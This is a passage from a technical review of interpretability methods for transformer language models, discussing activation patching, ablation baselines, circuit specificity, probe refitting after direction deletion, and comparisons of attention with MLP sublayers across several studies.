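where the brackets mean rounding down. The sixteens digit of 255 in base 16 has $D = 1$. One would calculate $16^1 = 16$, then 255/16 = 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is again 15.

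Linear probes recovered these intermediate results at the token that specifies $D$. They explained essentially all the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in the quotient, both before and after rounding. Predicting the same quantities directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 25% and 50%. These results don't establish that the model carried out the calculation in stages, because the probes also did well on untrained networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. A quantity can therefore be decodable from a network that doesn't use it.

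Darade and Thorat therefore tested what the answer positions read from that token. They repeated their patch of its keys and values, this time in every layer and with second questions that differed in just one of the three inputs:

| Input that differed | Gave the original answer | Gave the second question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The models behaved as if the answer positions read only $D$ from this token. Changing $N$ or $B$ in the second question would have changed the answer if those positions had read the quotient, and changing $B$ would have changed it if they had read $B^D$. A search for the attention routes the models needed also found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes. With only about a fifth of the candidate connections, the models still got 93.4% of the answers right.

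Darade and Thorat show that the answer doesn't depend on the quotient a probe finds at the $D$ token. The models might still compute the quotient at the answer positions, but Darade and Thorat didn't analyse how those positions combine the three inputs, which is the step where the MLPs would be most likely to contribute.

### Comparing recovery before and after each sublayer

These results support patching the signal just before a sublayer and again just after it to see whether recovery rises. If recovery is high at both points, the signal had already arrived, but if recovery rises from near 0 to near 1, the sublayer supplied the signal.

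Wu and colleagues applied a version of this check to the name task. At several points in GPT-2 small, they looked for a direction that carried the order of the names and counted how often patching it produced the predicted name. The rate was 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% in the stream leaving it. The MLPs scored 0%. So attention in layer 8 supplies most of the signal, with a smaller contribution from layer 7. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, even though the heads' combined output scored 48%. The same kind of gap between separate and combined scores makes Wen and colleagues' separate sublayer scores inconclusive.

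When information becomes easier to decode at a position after attention, a head may have only copied it from another position. In the bracket task, the type of the open bracket was already available at that bracket's own position, and the head copied it from there. To distinguish copying from computing, an experimenter also has to examine the positions that the head reads.

The check fails for MLPs if the experimenter patches the whole stream. An MLP receives only the stream at its own position, so restoring that stream just before the MLP also restores the MLP's output. The stream after the MLP is then the same as if the experimenter had patched it there, so recovery is equal at both points, however much the MLP computes. A jump in whole-stream recovery across a layer, like Yan's at layer 17, must therefore come from attention. This also holds in parallel layers like Pythia's, which have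 no point between the two sublayers to patch.

To detect computation by an MLP, the experimenter has to patch something narrower than the whole residual stream. In the report "The item is not closed", the stream before the MLP might represent "closed" and "not" separately. As shown earlier, no single direction then separates reports that support "open" from reports that support "closed". If the MLP combines the two words, such a direction exists after it. Patching that direction should reverse which answer the report supports, while patching any single direction before the MLP should not do so reliably. The experimenter should look for the direction in the residual stream, because a search of the MLP's hidden activations could find a dormant path instead.

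## How results depend on baselines, units and prompts

Anyone who ablates a sublayer has to choose a replacement value, the size of the unit to replace, and the prompts and model to test. When researchers infer a sublayer's role from an intervention, they usually assume that other reasonable choices would have given the same result.

### Zero, the mean and the best constant

Suppose one component writes 4 on every prompt. A second component writes −1 if the parcel is in the garage and −3 if it is in the kitchen. A neuron adds the two and applies ReLU, so it outputs 3 for the garage and 1 for the kitchen. Zero-ablating the first component leaves the neuron with −1 or −3, and it outputs 0 either way. The model's answer can then no longer depend on the room, although the ablated component carried no information about the parcel. The removal score would be 100%, even though it cancels constant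 contributions made directly to the output. Mean ablation would have no effect, because the component's mean output is also 4.

Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, can mislead too. If a head writes "name the capital" on every capitals prompt, its average over those prompts is the same instruction, so the ablation has no effect. If 15 of 20 prompts put the parcel in the garage and the rest put it in the kitchen, a head that writes +1 for the garage and −1 for the kitchen has a mean of +0.5, which still favours the garage. The mean may also be a value that the component never produces. With equal numbers of garage and kitchen prompts, the same head has a mean of 0, so a later MLP that uses only the size of that number receives 0 instead of the usual 1.

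In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss on } x \text{ with the component set to } a\big]$$

In the last example, $a^*$ would be +1 or −1 and the loss would not rise. Since no other constant gives a lower average loss on these prompts, any loss that remains comes from the component no longer varying with the prompt. An unbalanced set of prompts can still shift the constant toward the more common answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in the same year that the standard scores for circuits are fragile and depend on the ablation method.

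### Circuits that damage every task

Li and Subramani checked how much the baseline matters in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked the units of each model on 1,000 prompts per task and put a unit in the task's circuit if it was among the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They measured necessity, defined earlier, and a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the five other tasks.

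They used two ranking methods: the integrated-gradient method described earlier (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which holds attention weights and normalisation scales fixed when it computes gradients.

| Units and ranking method | Necessity: zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points: zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
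| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Using a different ranking method changed the necessity of head-and-MLP circuits fivefold, while switching from zero to mean ablation changed little. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

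In some of these models, the gap for EAP-IG is near zero because the circuits for different tasks share many of the same MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is 24 units. In all six tasks, 20 to 24 of those units were MLPs on a typical prompt, out of only 26 MLPs in the model. Ablating any task's circuit therefore removes most of the model's MLPs, which would probably hurt the other tasks too.

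The necessity scores are also weaker evidence for the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, because that circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLPs. The random control is supposed to contain as many heads and MLPs as the circuit, drawn from outside it, but there are no MLPs left to draw. The comparison is then at least partly between ablating MLPs and ablating heads, so a positive score doesn't show that these MLPs matter more for addition than other MLPs would.

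Some components did matter mainly for addition, though. Li and Subramani ablated only the components that appeared in the addition circuit on every prompt and were missing from the other task's circuit. Accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components unique to a task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself.

A low necessity score can also come from the task. Gemma 2 2B got about half of the true-or-false logic problems right before any ablation, which is chance level. No ablation can push accuracy much below that, so the near-zero necessity score on these problems is uninformative.

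### General damage and the comparison of sublayers

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged attention and MLPs in the same way, by setting some or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They tested five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model checked the damaged models' answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language ability that can follow brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage.

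Those rates are close, but the interventions behind them may differ a lot in size. In a small supplementary test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating MLP weights caused a peak disturbance in the residual stream about ten times as large as ablating attention keys did. In Gemma 3 1B, it was about twice as large. The key matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B hold 3.8 million weights, while the gate matrices, one of three types of MLP matrix, hold 103.5 million.

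There is a more basic mismatch. The MLPs in these models multiply two vectors entry by entry before the last matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(f(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad f(0) = 0$$

Zeroing $W_{\text{gate}}$ makes the MLP's whole output zero. Zeroing $W_K$ makes every attention score zero (if the keys have no bias term), so the head attends equally to all positions and still outputs the average of their value vectors. Because the first intervention removes more than the second, a larger accuracy drop from it doesn't show that the MLP does more of the task.

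Zeroing the same number of weights doesn't make two ablations comparable, because a small matrix can be critical. When Roll and colleagues zeroed all the key matrices in those 13 layers, answers shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged.

To compare ablations that did similar damage, Roll and colleagues also paired each MLP ablation in two models with an attention ablation in the same layer that changed the next-word probabilities and the final stream by similar amounts. The symptom rates still differed, with a median distance of 27.2 percentage points across all symptoms taken together. I expect noise alone to account for part of that difference, and a separate check helps estimate how much.

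In that check, two ablations of the same matrix, each zeroing different random weights, differed by 13.5 points on a shorter list of symptoms, compared with 17.3 points between ablations of keys and MLP matrices. Much of the difference between any two ablations may therefore be unrelated to the type of sublayer.

A control task makes comparisons between ablations fairer by helping to separate damage to the task being studied from general damage. Suppose that ablating the MLPs in some layers lowers accuracy by 60 points on addition and 55 on copying a word, while ablating attention in the same layers lowers it by 20 and 2. The drop on addition is three times as large for the MLPs, but subtracting the drop on copying leaves 5 points for the MLPs and 18 for attention. Subtraction is a crude correction because accuracy can't fall far below chance.

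### Heads, neurons and pieces of weight matrices

In Li and Subramani's study, neuron circuits varied much more from prompt to prompt than circuits of heads and MLPs. For a typical model and task, the shared circuit covered 88.6% of the heads and MLPs that ranked highest on a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the highest-ranking neurons, when both were ranked with EAP-IG.

A set of units shared across prompts can therefore miss the units that produce the answer on each one. Li and Subramani found a possible example on the name task in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream as a small number of active features. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times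 less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts. But the second ablation removed many more features, between 1,000 and 3,100 per prompt, so ablating a random set of the same size would be a useful control.

Heads may also be the wrong unit because a pair of heads can have a function that neither has alone. Suppose two heads write $s + t$ and $s - t$. Their sum is $2s$, so $t$ never reaches the rest of the model. Ablating the second head halves the signal $s$ and also lets $t$ through, which may disrupt something unrelated.

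Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for units in the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

and train the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input. The unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most harm. This is a much harder test than a single ablation, since it leaves less room for a backup that works only when everything else is intact. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces from the attention layers typically spanned several heads. An experimenter who ablated those heads one at a time would have cut through several computations at once. The model is tiny by current standards, so how far this holds in larger ones is an open question.

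### Deleting a single direction

The smallest unit that experimenters commonly ablate is one direction in the stream. They fit a probe for some quantity, take its direction $w$ (of length 1), and remove it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

A model that still works after the direction a probe reads is deleted from its residual stream may still need the quantity the probe measured, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose the stream holds the same number twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction gives $(0, y)$, and a newly fitted probe reads $y$ from the second copy without any loss. If the model uses the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change. If it uses the first, accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still there, so a large drop doesn't show that the deletion removed $y$ from the stream.

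Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on three tasks, including parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang then deleted one direction and refitted the probe in 60 combinations of model, task and training run. In 58 of them, the probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original.

To remove the quantity more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction until no new probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On parity, deleting one direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion reduced the transformers' above-chance accuracy by 94.5%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1%.

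That contrast is less informative than it looks, because Jiang measured it after the last of the four layers. Normally only normalisation and a linear output layer remain at that point. If no linear probe can read the parity, a linear output layer can hardly read it either, so a large drop is close to guaranteed. (In one run, a model of the Mamba type kept its full accuracy after a complete erasure, perhaps because normalisation made the parity readable again.)

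The bracket task gives better evidence. Jiang deleted directions after the transformer's first layer, so the three remaining layers could have compensated. Deleting 32 probe directions removed 82.9% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed 3.8%. Deleting 100 random directions removed 58.6%, so the comparison should be made at 32.

When removing a direction has no effect, the information it carried may still be present elsewhere in the model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval removed depth directions from their bracket transformers without any loss of accuracy, but only a probe refitted after the removal could show whether the depth information was gone. Similarly, if deleting the direction that an MLP writes has no effect, attention may have written the same information in another direction.

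### Other prompts and other architectures

In the letter-counting experiments on Pythia-410M, Li and colleagues also tested whether heads selected on one arrangement of the letters worked on another. Twelve heads selected with all the Cs first recovered 95.8% of the effect when all the Bs came first. In the opposite direction, recovery was only 12.9%, but that set had just one head. With eight heads in every set, recovery on a new arrangement ranged from −84% to 89%. A negative score means that the patch moved the model further from the target.

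Changing the wording of the answer cue did much less harm. The same heads still removed 64% to 93% of the effect and recovered 70% to 96%. So these heads worked with new wording but not always with a new order, and one could not have predicted this from their scores on the original prompts.

Model size also affects the results. Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after ablating single layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they damaged several layers together, zeroing a quarter of the gate weights produced repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the keys. Finding no effect from ablating one layer of a large model is therefore weak evidence that the sublayer is unimportant.

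Architecture can even reverse which sublayer looks more sensitive. Block Attention Residuals is a design in which each sublayer receives a weighted average of the embedding, summaries of earlier blocks of layers and the current state, in place of the plain running sum. A softmax sets the weights. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared a model trained this way with an ordinary model of the same size, 0.6 billion parameters, that ran through the same code with fixed weights. The task was to look up a value in a short list in the prompt. Javadov removed one source at a time from the inputs of either the attention sublayers or the MLPs, rescaled the other weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell:

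| Source removed | Ordinary model: attention / MLP | Trained with the new design: attention / MLP |
|---|---|---|
| current state | 2.64 / 8.82 | 2.44 / 1.25 |
| embedding | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 6.38 |
| older blocks | 0.04 / −0.02 | 1.89 / −0.19 |

Removing the current state hurt the ordinary model most through its MLPs and the other model most through its attention. Part of this difference comes from how much weight was removed. The ordinary model's fixed weights gave the current state 84% of the total, whereas the other model's trained weights gave it 60% in the MLPs and 34% in the attention sublayers, so the removal was a bigger change in the ordinary model. The amount of weight can't explain the result for the embedding, which had only 23% of the weight in the MLPs but the largest effect of all.

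The experiment changed what the sublayers received but left their own outputs in place, so it tests what each sublayer depends on. Javadov tested only one model of each kind, and the fixed weights altered the ordinary model's outputs even before any ablation. Still, the two models were about equally accurate (56% and 54%, with four options), and studying only one would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Pythia's parallel layers pose a milder version of the same problem.

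### Controls for a comparison of attention and MLPs

| Possible problem | Control | Result that supports a role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Any ablation of this size breaks the model. | Ablate random components of the same type, or ones that disturb the stream equally. | The chosen components do clearly more damage. |
| The replacement value is abnormal or keeps the signal. | Repeat with zero, a mean over balanced prompts and values from another prompt. | The effect is similar each time. |
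| The components serve every task. | Run the same ablation on unrelated tasks that the model does equally well. | The task of interest suffers most. |
| The signal survives in another direction. | Refit the probe after the deletion. | The new probe is close to chance. |
| The components fit only the prompts used to select them. | Keep the set fixed and change the wording, order and answer words. | The effect persists. |

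Random controls are harder to arrange for MLPs than for heads because a model has so few MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLPs, so a random set of 20 MLPs shares at least 14 with any other set of 20. Sampling MLP neurons instead avoids this problem, since the model has almost 240,000 of them.
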